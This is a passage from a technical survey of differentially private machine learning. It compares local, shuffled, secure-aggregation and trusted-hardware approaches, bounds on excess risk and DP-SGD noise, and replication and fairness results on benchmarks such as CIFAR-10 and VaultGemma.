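| 1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 61.9 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 68.5 |

The 64-band version gains four percentage points of accuracy at ε = 8 and none at ε = 0.5. The four-point gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy at ε = 8 rose from 24.7% to 30.6% and the intervals do not overlap.

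Too much correlation can lower accuracy. At ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, another 64-band method reached only 44.4%, five points below DP-SGD. The developer can avoid such losses by adjusting the number of bands to ε, because a banded method with one band is DP-SGD. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, point out that the earlier banded methods did no better than DP-SGD over a large range of ε for this reason.

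Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews. At ε = 8, every method scored between 90.4% and 91.7%, and the differences were too small to rank the methods.

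## Who has to be trusted with the raw data

Unlike local differential privacy (LDP), standard output and inner perturbation require people to trust whoever trains the model. Raw data is a liability even for an honest holder, because thieves can steal it and courts can order the holder to hand it over. *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (Joseph, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives both risks as practical reasons why companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted local collection.

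### The price of trusting nobody

In the worked example, averaging 10,000 locally randomised feature vectors leaves an error of 0.097 per coordinate, against 0.00097 for a trusted holder. The local error falls as 1/√n and the central error as 1/n, so the ratio between them is √n, which is 100 here and grows with the dataset. Local collection would need 100 million people to match the error a trusted holder gets from 10,000.

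The 10,000 people are a sample, so even their exact average would typically differ from the wider population's average by about 0.0014 per coordinate. The trusted holder's noise is smaller than this sampling error, but the local noise is about 70 times the sampling error. The 10,000 locally randomised records therefore give about as accurate an estimate of the population average as two records without noise.

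Gaussian noise is part of the problem. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) gives a better mechanism for vectors. For a feature vector of length 1 at ε = 1, the device sends a vector of length 19 in a random direction that has a 73.1% chance of being within 90 degrees of the true one. On average, the sent vector equals the true vector. With 10,000 people, the error is 0.027 per coordinate, and the records are worth about 27 clean ones.

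### Local collection at Google and Apple

Google's RAPPOR, which Úlfar Erlingsson, Vasyl Pihur and Aleksandra Korolova described in 2014, collects strings such as a Chrome user's home page address. The browser turns the string into a short pattern of bits, randomises the bits once and stores the result. It then adds fresh randomness to the stored pattern for every report. A server that averages years of reports can remove the fresh randomness, but it only recovers the stored noisy pattern. This protection holds while the string stays the same, and a new string needs a new pattern.

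Apple's system, which collects statistics such as emoji use, draws fresh noise for each report and limits how many reports a device sends per day. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined the macOS version and found that each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 per day. Under simple composition, a month of reports could therefore reach ε = 480, so the ε of a single report is a poor guide to the privacy loss from continued collection.

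The noise also hides signals that companies want to see. According to Capano and colleagues, Google's local telemetry failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

### Why no local method can close the gap

Anyone who can estimate an average accurately can also tell apart two populations with different averages. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, prove that randomised reports make this hard. Let P₁ and P₂ be two possible populations, and M₁ and M₂ the distributions of one person's noisy report under each. Then

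D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min(4, e^2ε) · (e^ε − 1)² · ‖P₁ − P₂‖²

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence a single report gives for one population over the other. The distance ‖P₁ − P₂‖ is the fraction of people whose records would have to change to turn one population into the other.

The proof starts from the definition of LDP, which implies that changing a fraction t of the population changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most about 1 + (e^ε − 1)t. The evidence from a report is proportional to the square of that small relative change.

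Suppose researchers want to know whether a condition that affects one person in 1,000 is present. A set of 3,000 clean records has a 95% chance of including at least one case, which is enough to answer the question. With randomised response at ε = 1, they need about 3.7 million people to bring the standard error of the estimated rate down to half the rate itself.

For ε up to about 1, the bound limits the effective sample size to about ε²n, down from n. For many problems with d features, Duchi and colleagues show that it falls further, to about ε²n/d. In the worked example that is 200 people, ignoring constants. Their mechanisms match the bounds up to constant factors, so better noise can improve the constants but not the rate. The penalty is small for a single yes-or-no question, where at ε = 1 the 10,000 randomised labels carry about as much information as 1,900 unrandomised ones.

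For some tasks the gap is exponential. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) proves that local learners can learn exactly what a learner can learn from statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average of some function over the population, possibly with a small error. One direction of the proof is easy, because people can answer a query through randomised response and the server can average their reports.

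The other half simulates a person's noisy report without using that person's data. The simulator draws a report as if from some fixed record, then keeps it with a probability that depends on how common that report is in the population, which a statistical query can estimate. Because the probability of any given report differs by at most a factor of e^ε between records, the simulator rarely has to discard many draws, and rough estimates are enough.

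Parity functions are hard to learn from statistical queries. Suppose each record has 50 yes-or-no features, and its label is 1 when an odd number of the features in some secret subset are "yes". Labels from two different subsets agree on exactly half of all possible records, so an average gives almost no information about which subset is right, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A trusted holder of the raw data can find the subset by solving linear equations, and the private version by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues needs roughly 1/ε times as many records. Logistic regression is easier for local learners because its gradients are averages.

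### What interaction buys

Many of the bounds above allow the server to choose each question after seeing earlier answers. Local learning is even harder when the server must fix all its questions in advance. Daniely and Feldman (2018), in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation*, show this for rules that classify records by the sign of a weighted sum, as logistic regression does. If nothing is known about how the features are distributed, any one-shot local method needs a number of people that grows exponentially with the number of features, while an interactive method needs only polynomially many.

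Daniely and Feldman's proof extracts a fixed list of functions from any successful one-shot learner. Whichever rule is correct, at least one of these functions has to correlate with it. A short list can exist only if every rule in the class separates its positive and negative examples with a wide margin, possibly after a transformation of the features. Weighted sums in general do not have that property. This is a worst-case result. They also show that one round is enough for wide-margin rules when the learner already knows the distribution of the features.

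Asking the same person more than once usually adds little. Joseph and colleagues convert any protocol in which each person's privacy losses add up to ε into one that asks each person only once and needs at most a constant factor more people. They also prove that a simple one-shot test is optimal for a large class of two-hypothesis testing problems.

The exceptions are protocols in which the separate privacy losses add up to far more than the true total. For example, each person might hold one of 100 items, and in round j only the holders of item j give a randomised answer while everyone else reports a fair coin flip. The server receives 100 answers from each person, but only one of them depends on the person's item. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a problem for which protocols that can query people repeatedly need exponentially fewer participants than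 protocols that query each person once.

In practice, phones go offline and each round takes time. Daniely and Feldman note that deployed local systems use very few rounds, usually one.

### Shuffling

The lower bounds apply when the server can link each report to its sender. Google's Prochlo system, from 2017, removed that link by placing a shuffler between the devices and the server. Each device randomises its report with a local guarantee ε₀ and encrypts it so that only the server can read it. The shuffler can identify the senders but cannot read their reports, which it forwards in random order.

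Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, prove that the shuffled reports satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n))

The formula applies as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))), which is 3.9 in the worked example. In that example, a local ε₀ of 1 becomes a central ε of 0.20. A developer who only needs a central ε of 1 can let people use ε₀ = 3.6, which adds far less noise than ε₀ = 1.

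The reason is the "clones" in the title. Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except one person's, and has narrowed that one down to two candidates. LDP guarantees that every other person's report has at least an e^−ε₀ chance of looking exactly like a report from one of the two candidates. At ε₀ = 3.6 this gives about 270 such clones, split at random between the two candidates. The size of either group varies by about 8 by chance, which hides the one additional report from the real person.

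The table compares the noise in two statistics from the worked example, each computed with the whole budget of ε = 1. The local and shuffled feature averages use the mechanism with random directions.

| Arrangement | Number of +1 labels | Average feature, per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Local reports | 96 people | 0.027 |
| Shuffled reports | 17 people | 0.013 |
| Trusted holder | 1.4 people | 0.00097 |

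Shuffling therefore closes part of the gap between local reports and a trusted data holder. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) proves that when each person sends one message, the error in a sum of real numbers grows at least as n^(1/6), compared with √n for local reports and a constant for a trusted holder. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) shows that the error can come close to the trusted holder's if people send slightly more than one message each on average. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) tightens the privacy calculation by connecting the clone argument with the older "blanket" argument.

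If the shuffler and the server collude, people keep only their local guarantee, ε₀ = 3.6 in the example. Users can also collude with the server by telling it which reports are theirs, which leaves fewer reports to hide everyone else's. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) cites a rise in ε from 1 to 7.2 when 10% of 600,000 users collude, at δ = 10⁻¹².

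The formula above does not support that figure, since it gives an ε of about 1.03 with a tenth of the users gone. A value near 7 is roughly the local guarantee of a single unshuffled report, so reaching it would require almost everyone else to collude. But a malicious server may be able to arrange that. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that an attacker who controls large numbers of fake accounts can remove the protection the remaining users get from being mixed with others.

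### Secure aggregation

DP-SGD needs only the sum of the clipped gradients, and secure aggregation lets a server compute that sum without seeing the individual gradients. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked value looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum.

Exact sums can still expose individuals, so the sum needs noise. In the worked example, the sum of the feature vectors needs noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 per coordinate. The 10,000 people can produce this together if each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.097 per coordinate before masking. That much noise barely protects a single record, but the server never sees a record without its mask. Capano and colleagues find that this "partial noise" is the most common way to combine cryptography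 with differential privacy, since each participant can draw it locally.

Secure aggregation with differential privacy is almost as accurate as giving the raw data to a trusted holder. It loses a little accuracy because the masks work on whole numbers. Apple uses this combination to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph, according to Capano and colleagues. The privacy guarantee depends on computational assumptions as well as noise, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it.

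Participants also have to trust one another. If 10% of them leave out their noise or reveal it to the server, the remaining noise is 5% smaller, which the others can make up for by adding slightly more. Takagi and Hasegawa warn that the server could invent most of the participants, which would leave little noise to protect the real ones.

Training also reveals an aggregate at every step. Running all of training on encrypted data would hide these aggregates, but Capano and colleagues measured it at up to 1,000 times slower than ordinary training.

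### Noise correlated between users

Local noise can come close to central accuracy if users coordinate their noise with one another, which is different from correlating noise across training steps. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*, assume a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Each user sends their value plus noise, and the complete list of messages satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. They prove that the error of the sum can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error a trusted data holder could achieve.

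With two users, one adds a large random number to their message and the other adds its negative, plus a little noise that does not cancel. Each message is then almost unreadable, but the sum contains only the small noise. For n users, Pathegama and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that the first one points along the sum. They put nearly optimal central noise on that coordinate and very wide noise on the other n − 1. The wide noise uses very little of the privacy budget and does not appear in the sum.

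The guarantee holds even if all the other users collude with the server and reveal their values and noise, because the uncertainty left in the last person's message is about as large as the noise used in the central model. Collusion does weaken the guarantee in secure aggregation when each user adds only part of the noise.

The lower bounds assume that users share no secrets hidden from the server. Here users share randomness that the server never sees, so the result does not contradict those bounds. They could set up this randomness in advance or over encrypted channels, but Pathegama and colleagues leave open how to generate it efficiently and securely. Earlier work had achieved the same result for Gaussian noise and squared error.

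The construction would also be fragile in a large deployment. To count the labels of 10,000 people at ε = 1, with a tenth of the privacy budget allocated to the wide noise, the printed formula adds noise with a standard deviation of about 140,000 to each message. This noise has to cancel across the messages to leave an error of one or two people. If a single phone loses its connection before sending its message, the cancellation fails and the count is useless. The theorem covers only sums, so training a model would require repeating the procedure for every gradient step.

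### Trusted hardware in Gboard

Another approach is to process the raw data on a central computer inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The TEE also produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, which outsiders can compare with published code.

Google now trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. In the older system, phones computed gradients on their own data and the server combined them. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* described a combination of secure aggregation and differential privacy in 2023. Phone owners could in principle inspect the software on their phones, but they had no way to verify what the server did. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the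 new system:

1. Google publishes the training program and the fingerprints of the software that runs it in a public log. The program includes the noise and a limit on the total privacy loss.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy that names the permitted program.
3. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to a TEE running that program.
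4. The program trains the model inside the TEEs and releases only noisy versions of the weights.

Outside experts can read the program and check that it adds enough central noise. Daly and colleagues call this a first for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. But the training data now leaves the phone, though only in encrypted form.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system matched the existing production model on typing speed and on how often users corrected suggestions. Its privacy loss under zCDP was ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after Daly and colleagues adjusted that figure to assume the same noise mechanism. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The simple conversion formula gives ε ≈ 4.7 and 8.3 respectively at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the threefold reduction in ρ is less than a twofold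 reduction in ε. The new ρ is also not much lower than the best of Google's earlier values. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports ρ from 0.25 to 1.86 for the models then in use.

The improvement comes from scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on Wi-Fi in each round, so some took part often and others never. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, it used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then used all of them equally. Once the data is on the server, the program can space out each phone's contributions, so correlated noise hides them better. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with up to eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart, in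 the old system. For the same ρ of 0.232, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

### What Gboard users still have to trust

The guarantee depends on AMD and Intel, whose processors protect the data and sign the fingerprints. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limits. For example, an operator may learn something about the data from which parts of memory a program reads and when. Programs can hide these patterns, but doing so slows them down. Murakami and colleagues estimate that computing a central histogram this way for 100 million users and 100 million items would take about 270 days. Their own algorithms, which shuffle the data inside the TEE and add dummy records, need at most 16 hours.

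The TEE proves which program ran but not that the program's noise is correct, so someone also has to read the published code. Developers can keep some of the per-user processing secret, as long as the public part still limits each user's influence. Phones encrypt their data with keys that are meant to expire, but the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

The operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Daly and colleagues cannot rely on the secrecy of random batches in their privacy analysis. They expect a lower privacy loss with the same noise if they can hide the selection. The largest model they have trained so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, and they expect larger models to need GPUs inside the protected environment.

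Takagi and Hasegawa describe a further risk, in which an operator restarts a TEE from an old saved state and repeats a training round with different participants. This is especially dangerous with correlated noise, because later noise partly cancels earlier noise and a repeated round can help uncover that noise. Gboard's key service keeps a protected record of what the program has already released. After a crash, the program can resume only from a point at or after its latest release. Takagi and Hasegawa propose having randomly chosen phones check the saved state in every round. A forged state would pass this check with a probability of about one in 100 million.

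## How much accuracy each family costs

Noise that people add to their own records reduces accuracy far more than noise added by a trusted data holder. Among the methods that rely on a trusted holder, the differences are smaller and harder to measure. For convex losses, theorists have proved how accurate any private method can be, so they can check which methods reach that limit. For neural networks, the evidence comes mostly from experiments, many of which compare methods under privacy guarantees that are not equivalent.

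### The limit for convex losses

The limit comes from Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), whose paper shares the main title *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* with the one by Chaudhuri and colleagues. They consider convex losses whose gradient has norm at most L, and weights from a region of diameter R. Their results are for the sum of the losses, so the figures here are theirs divided by n. With d weights, the lowest excess risk that an (ε, δ)-private method can guarantee is of order RL·s, up to logarithmic factors, where

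s = √(d ln(1/δ)) / (nε)

In the worked example, s is 0.0024.

The lower bound holds even for very simple problems, such as minimizing the loss −w·x over weights w of length at most 1. The best weights point in the direction of the average record, so a learner with very low excess risk would reveal d averages more accurately than differential privacy allows.

Output perturbation falls short of this limit. If the loss is not strongly convex, the developer has to add regularisation of strength λ, which gives a noise vector with length of order Ls/λ. For a smooth loss, the noise raises the loss in proportion to (Ls/λ)², and regularisation raises it in proportion to λR². Choosing λ to balance these effects gives an excess risk proportional to s^(2/3). In the worked example, ten times as many records lowered the best λ from 0.004 to about 0.0008 and the loss bound by the same factor of nearly five,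 whereas a method at the limit would improve tenfold. If the loss has corners, as the hinge loss does, the excess risk falls only as √s.

Objective perturbation reaches the limit for smooth losses. Its noise is a linear term with a random slope of length about Ls, which raises the loss by at most (Ls)²/(2λ). With λ = Ls/R, noise and regularisation together raise the loss by about RL·s. But the method's privacy proof needs a smooth loss, and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta show that smoothing the hinge loss first, as Chaudhuri and colleagues do, can raise the excess risk by a factor of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 records.

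Noisy SGD reaches the limit without requiring a smooth loss. At each step it picks one random record and adds noise to that record's gradient. Random sampling keeps the privacy loss low enough to run n² steps on n records, or 100 million steps for 10,000 records. Even without privacy, methods that use only gradients need on the order of n² gradients to reach comparable accuracy on a non-smooth loss.

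The table gives each method's excess risk as a multiple of RL, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Smooth convex loss | Convex loss with corners |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation, once | s^(2/3) | √s |
| Objective perturbation | s | s√n, after smoothing |
| Noisy SGD | s | s |
| Lower limit | s | s |

Pure ε-differential privacy raises the limit to d/(nε), about √d times as high, and the exponential mechanism reaches it. For strongly convex losses under pure privacy, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta combine two methods, neither of which is optimal alone. Output perturbation finds a small region that contains the minimiser, and the exponential mechanism then picks weights from that region.

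With a strongly convex loss and δ > 0, the limit is lower, of order L²s²/λ. The error of output perturbation can exceed this limit by a factor of up to κ, the ratio of the loss's largest to its smallest curvature, which is at most 26 in the worked example. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) notes that, unlike objective perturbation, the method does not need a twice-differentiable loss in which each record adds curvature in only one direction. With a fast solver, output perturbation takes on the order of n + √(nκ) gradient computations, about 10,500 in the worked example. An earlier version based on plain gradient descent needed nκ, or 260,000.

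### How output perturbation catches up

A developer usually cares about the loss on new data, which is uncertain even without privacy because the training records are only a sample. For convex losses, the lowest excess risk on new data is of order

RL · (1/√n + s)

In the worked example, the sampling term is 0.01 and the privacy term is 0.0024. Ignoring constants, the privacy term would exceed the sampling term above about 870 features.

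Feldman and colleagues reach this rate for smooth losses with n gradients, using output perturbation in phases. The first algorithm to reach the rate, from 2019, needed about n^1.5 gradients, or a million in the worked example. With their method, if there are no more weights than records and ε is not too small, privacy requires no extra computation and increases the excess risk bound by at most a constant factor.

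Snowball-SGD also reaches the rate, with inner perturbation. It makes one pass with noisy gradients and releases only the final weights. Because nobody sees the earlier weights, the noise from later steps also helps hide the records used earlier. Records used near the end get less of this protection, so the algorithm uses larger batches there to reduce each record's share of the average gradient. The developer cannot release the average of the weights from all steps instead, because it can be much less private than the final weights.

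Phased output perturbation works less well when the model limits the sum of the absolute values of its weights, a constraint suited to problems where few features matter. For a Gaussian noise vector, that sum grows in proportion to d, whereas the Euclidean length grows in proportion to √d. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2021) therefore runs a private optimiser in each phase.

These rates leave out constants, which often determine which of two methods with the same rate is more accurate. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) argues that noisy gradient descent does better than its worst-case bound because the noise keeps moving the weights through regions where the loss has more than its guaranteed minimum curvature. The paper concludes that output and objective perturbation cannot benefit in this way. This is true of output perturbation,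 but objective perturbation does benefit from the curvature that the records add.

Redberg and colleagues think DP-SGD's reputation is partly due to how much attention researchers have given it. For linear models, their version of objective perturbation needs on the order of n log n gradient computations to reach the optimal rate. Their analysis also makes comparisons fairer by counting the privacy loss from choosing settings such as the learning rate for DP-SGD and λ for objective perturbation.

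### A lower limit on DP-SGD's noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit that also covers neural networks. They study one pass over shuffled data split into M batches. The attacker sees every noisy gradient and knows the other records' contributions, as the definition of differential privacy allows.

For each of the M batches, the attacker subtracts the known contributions, projects what is left onto the direction of the target's gradient, and divides by the noise's standard deviation to get one number. These numbers are all standard normal draws if the target was not in the data, but one is shifted up by 1/σ if it was, where σ is the noise multiplier. The largest of M standard normal draws is typically a little below √(2 ln M), and a shift larger than that tends to stand out, so the attacker does clearly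 better than guessing when σ is at or below 1/√(2 ln M).

With 100 batches, the threshold is σ = 0.33. An attacker who announces a member whenever the largest number exceeds 1/σ has a false-alarm rate of about 11% and misses 44% of members. The two errors add up to 55%, compared with 100% for random guessing. When batches are drawn at random, the attacker's advantage is about a third smaller.

Ertan and van Dijk's theorem rules out very small values of σ in DP-SGD, but it does not support their conclusion that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy under the standard definition. Accuracy depends on the noise in the average gradient, which is σ times the clipping norm divided by the batch size. Their own CIFAR-10 results illustrate this. The table gives test accuracy after 25 passes over shuffled data, with σ at the threshold for each batch size.

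| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

The noise multiplier rises down the table while the accuracy loss shrinks. Apart from the clipping norm, the models used settings tuned for training without noise, which probably exaggerates the accuracy lost to privacy.

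Noise at the threshold gives almost no privacy guarantee. With batches of 128, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass over the data and 219 after 25. Private training with a useful ε uses more noise than this. VaultGemma, for example, was trained with σ = 0.614, while its roughly 24,500 steps per pass put the threshold at σ = 0.22. Other researchers have trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 to 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, far above the 43.4% here, which came with a much weaker guarantee.

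With batches of 128, a text classifier with 136 million parameters had a private accuracy of 53.9% after 10 passes and 82.6% after 25, while its non-private accuracy stayed near 91%. These are the paper's own results, and they do not fit its argument that more training cannot close the gap.

### Experiments across the families

Few experiments test input, inner and output perturbation side by side. Jarin and Eshete compared all five of their noise positions on logistic regression and three (input, gradients and predictions) on neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, a loan dataset and a COVID-19 patient dataset, with ε from 0.01 to 10,000.

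Adding noise to the predictions reduced accuracy the least for every model and dataset. For logistic regression, adding noise to the objective or the gradients generally reduced accuracy less than adding it to the trained weights. At small ε, both objective and output perturbation produced models close to random guessing. This is expected in theory for output perturbation, since the weights in the worked example would need noise of 9.7 per coordinate at ε = 0.01.

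The first result conflicts with *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), which found that private training was often more accurate than private prediction. The results can differ because ε covers every answer from a model with noisy weights, but only a fixed number of noisy predictions. Any ranking of the two methods therefore needs to specify the number of queries.

Jarin and Eshete take their input methods from Fukuchi and colleagues for logistic regression and from *Input Perturbation* (2020) for neural networks. Both guarantees are meant for the trained model, so the results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by hiding records from the party that trains the model, which would take far more noise.

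Selvarathnam, Ragel and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy vs Utility analysis when applying Differential Privacy on Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested naive Bayes, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on Netflix film ratings and shopping records. They concluded that noise reduces accuracy less the later it is added. This appears to contradict the finding that noise on the weights reduces accuracy more than noise on the objective.

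Much of the conflict comes from how the methods are labeled. For logistic regression, the "after training" method in Selvarathnam and colleagues adds noise to the objective, which is inner perturbation. Their neural networks have noise only in the data or the gradients, and they added up the privacy loss of the gradient steps with a loose composition rule, which makes inner perturbation look worse than it is.

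Their input perturbation results also come from an extreme setting. Each Netflix user has 1,000 attributes, with ratings from 1 to 5. Splitting ε = 1 across all of them requires Laplace noise of scale 4,000 on each rating. Giving every rating the full ε = 1 would keep the noise small, but the guarantee for a whole user would then be ε = 1,000. The models trained on noisy data were also tested on noisy data, so the measured accuracy includes errors that would not occur with clean inputs.

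More recent work mostly compares methods within one family. The exception is work on certified bounds on predictions, where DP-SGD with well-chosen settings was more accurate. Results on CIFAR-10 also allow a rough comparison between families. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects the accuracies that recent papers report, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

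| Approach | Other data used | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with tighter privacy accounting | none | 3 | 69.3% |
| Teachers and a student | some unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 2.92 | 70.8% |
| DP-SGD with data augmentation | none | 8 | 81.4% |
| DP-SGD with a modified network | none | 8 | 82.5% |
| DP-SGD after pretraining on artificial images | images from random processes | 1 | 72.3% |
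| Fine-tuning a pretrained network | ImageNet | 1 | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a different clipping method | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |

At an ε near 3, the teacher-student method, which adds noise to predictions, and DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients, are within two percentage points of each other in accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large public image collection, makes a much bigger difference than the choice between them. On ImageNet itself, a network trained from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on 300 million other images reached 81.7% at ε = 4. In the pretrained cases, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

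### How many reported gains hold up

Comparing published accuracies is risky because the noise makes results vary from run to run. If ten teams each test a change that has no effect, the best of their ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so one team will probably seem to have found an improvement.

Bao and Bindschaedler reran 11 recent methods for private image classification, each reported to have the best results at the time. They ran every method several times and used paired t-tests to check whether differences were larger than chance would produce. They also calculated Cohen's d, the size of the difference relative to the spread of the results.

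Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the results of all 11 methods in the original papers' settings, but only seven methods achieved everything their papers had claimed when the dataset or network changed. The papers behind the weaker methods tended to report a single run, test few tasks, or combine several changes without testing each one alone. The replication covers only images and a trusted data holder, so it does not show whether claims about language models or local noise would hold.

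The same caution applies to a 2026 result on language models. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, researchers at JetBrains fine-tuned Mellum, a four-billion-parameter code-completion model, on the company's own Kotlin code, using LoRA and DP-SGD with ε of about 30. The scores below come from an internal test set.

| Model | Text overlap with the true code | Rating by a language model | Longest run of correct lines |
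|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the gain from fine-tuning on the first measure and 70% to 73% on the other two. But it trained on only 80,000 examples before its privacy budget ran out, while the non-private model trained on eight million. The gap between them therefore reflects both the noise and the smaller amount of training data. Training a non-private model on the same 80,000 examples would separate the two effects.

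The guarantee is also weak. The run used σ = 0.27, which is below Ertan and van Dijk's threshold of 0.31 for about 156 batches. The code model's ε of 30 is 15 times VaultGemma's, but its privacy unit is also larger, since one example can contain up to 8,192 tokens. Eight VaultGemma sequences contain that much text, and the group privacy bound gives them ε = 16, so the code model's ε is about twice as large for the same amount of text.

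### VaultGemma's scores

A model trained privately from the start loses much more accuracy. The *VaultGemma* report compares its one-billion-parameter model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the approximate score for random guessing.

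| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported | 33 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

VaultGemma's margin over guessing is about four-fifths of Gemma 3's on questions about social situations, two-fifths on HellaSwag and under a third on TriviaQA. Trivia answers often depend on facts that appear in few documents, so limiting the influence of each sequence should affect them most.

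Some of the gap also comes from VaultGemma using the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, both of which Gemma 3 improved. But VaultGemma's training used far more computation than a non-private model of its size needs, so the gap would be wider if both models were trained with the same amount of computation.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Accuracy losses can be very uneven across classes, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues cut the number of 8s in the MNIST handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, then compared a small neural network trained on this data with ordinary SGD to one trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.55 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

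| Test images | Training images | SGD | DP-SGD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 54,649 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 10.8 points |
| The digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7.1 points |
| The digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68.1 points |

The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so the 8s account for roughly 60% of the total drop. The other nine digits lost between four and five points on average.

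A batch of 256 contains two or three 8s on average. Clipping limits every gradient to the same maximum length, and the noise can be as large as the combined contribution of the 8s. The network therefore learns little about 8s, and their gradients stay large, with an average norm above 100 late in training. Clipping removes a larger part of these gradients than of the others. Training for longer did not close the accuracy gap.

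The smaller group does not always lose more accuracy. Xu and colleagues also trained logistic regression to predict income from two census datasets. In the US data, men made up two-thirds of the records but lost 7.4 points of accuracy at ε = 3.1, while women lost 2.8. In the Dutch data, the two groups were equally large, but men lost 15.3 points at ε = 2.66 and women lost 4.7, although the non-private model had been more accurate for men. In both datasets, the men's gradients were larger on average.

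Group size and gradient size both appear in their bound on the error, which applies Amin and colleagues' bound for capped contributions to each group. For a group with b records in the batch, gradients gᵢ and Laplace noise of scale C/ε, the expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

(1/b) · [C/ε + Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)]

The noise term is larger for small groups, and the clipping term is larger for groups whose gradients often exceed C.

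DPSGD-F gives each group its own clipping norm. At every step, it counts how many gradients in each group have a norm above a base value, and adds noise to the counts. A group whose share of gradients above the base value is typical of the batch gets a clipping norm of twice the base value, and a group with double that share gets three times. The noise added to the gradients is scaled to the largest clipping norm in use, so the overall guarantee holds. People in groups with a smaller clipping norm get stronger protection than the guarantee requires, and the model learns less from them. The developer must know which group each record belongs to.

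### Private training and false statements

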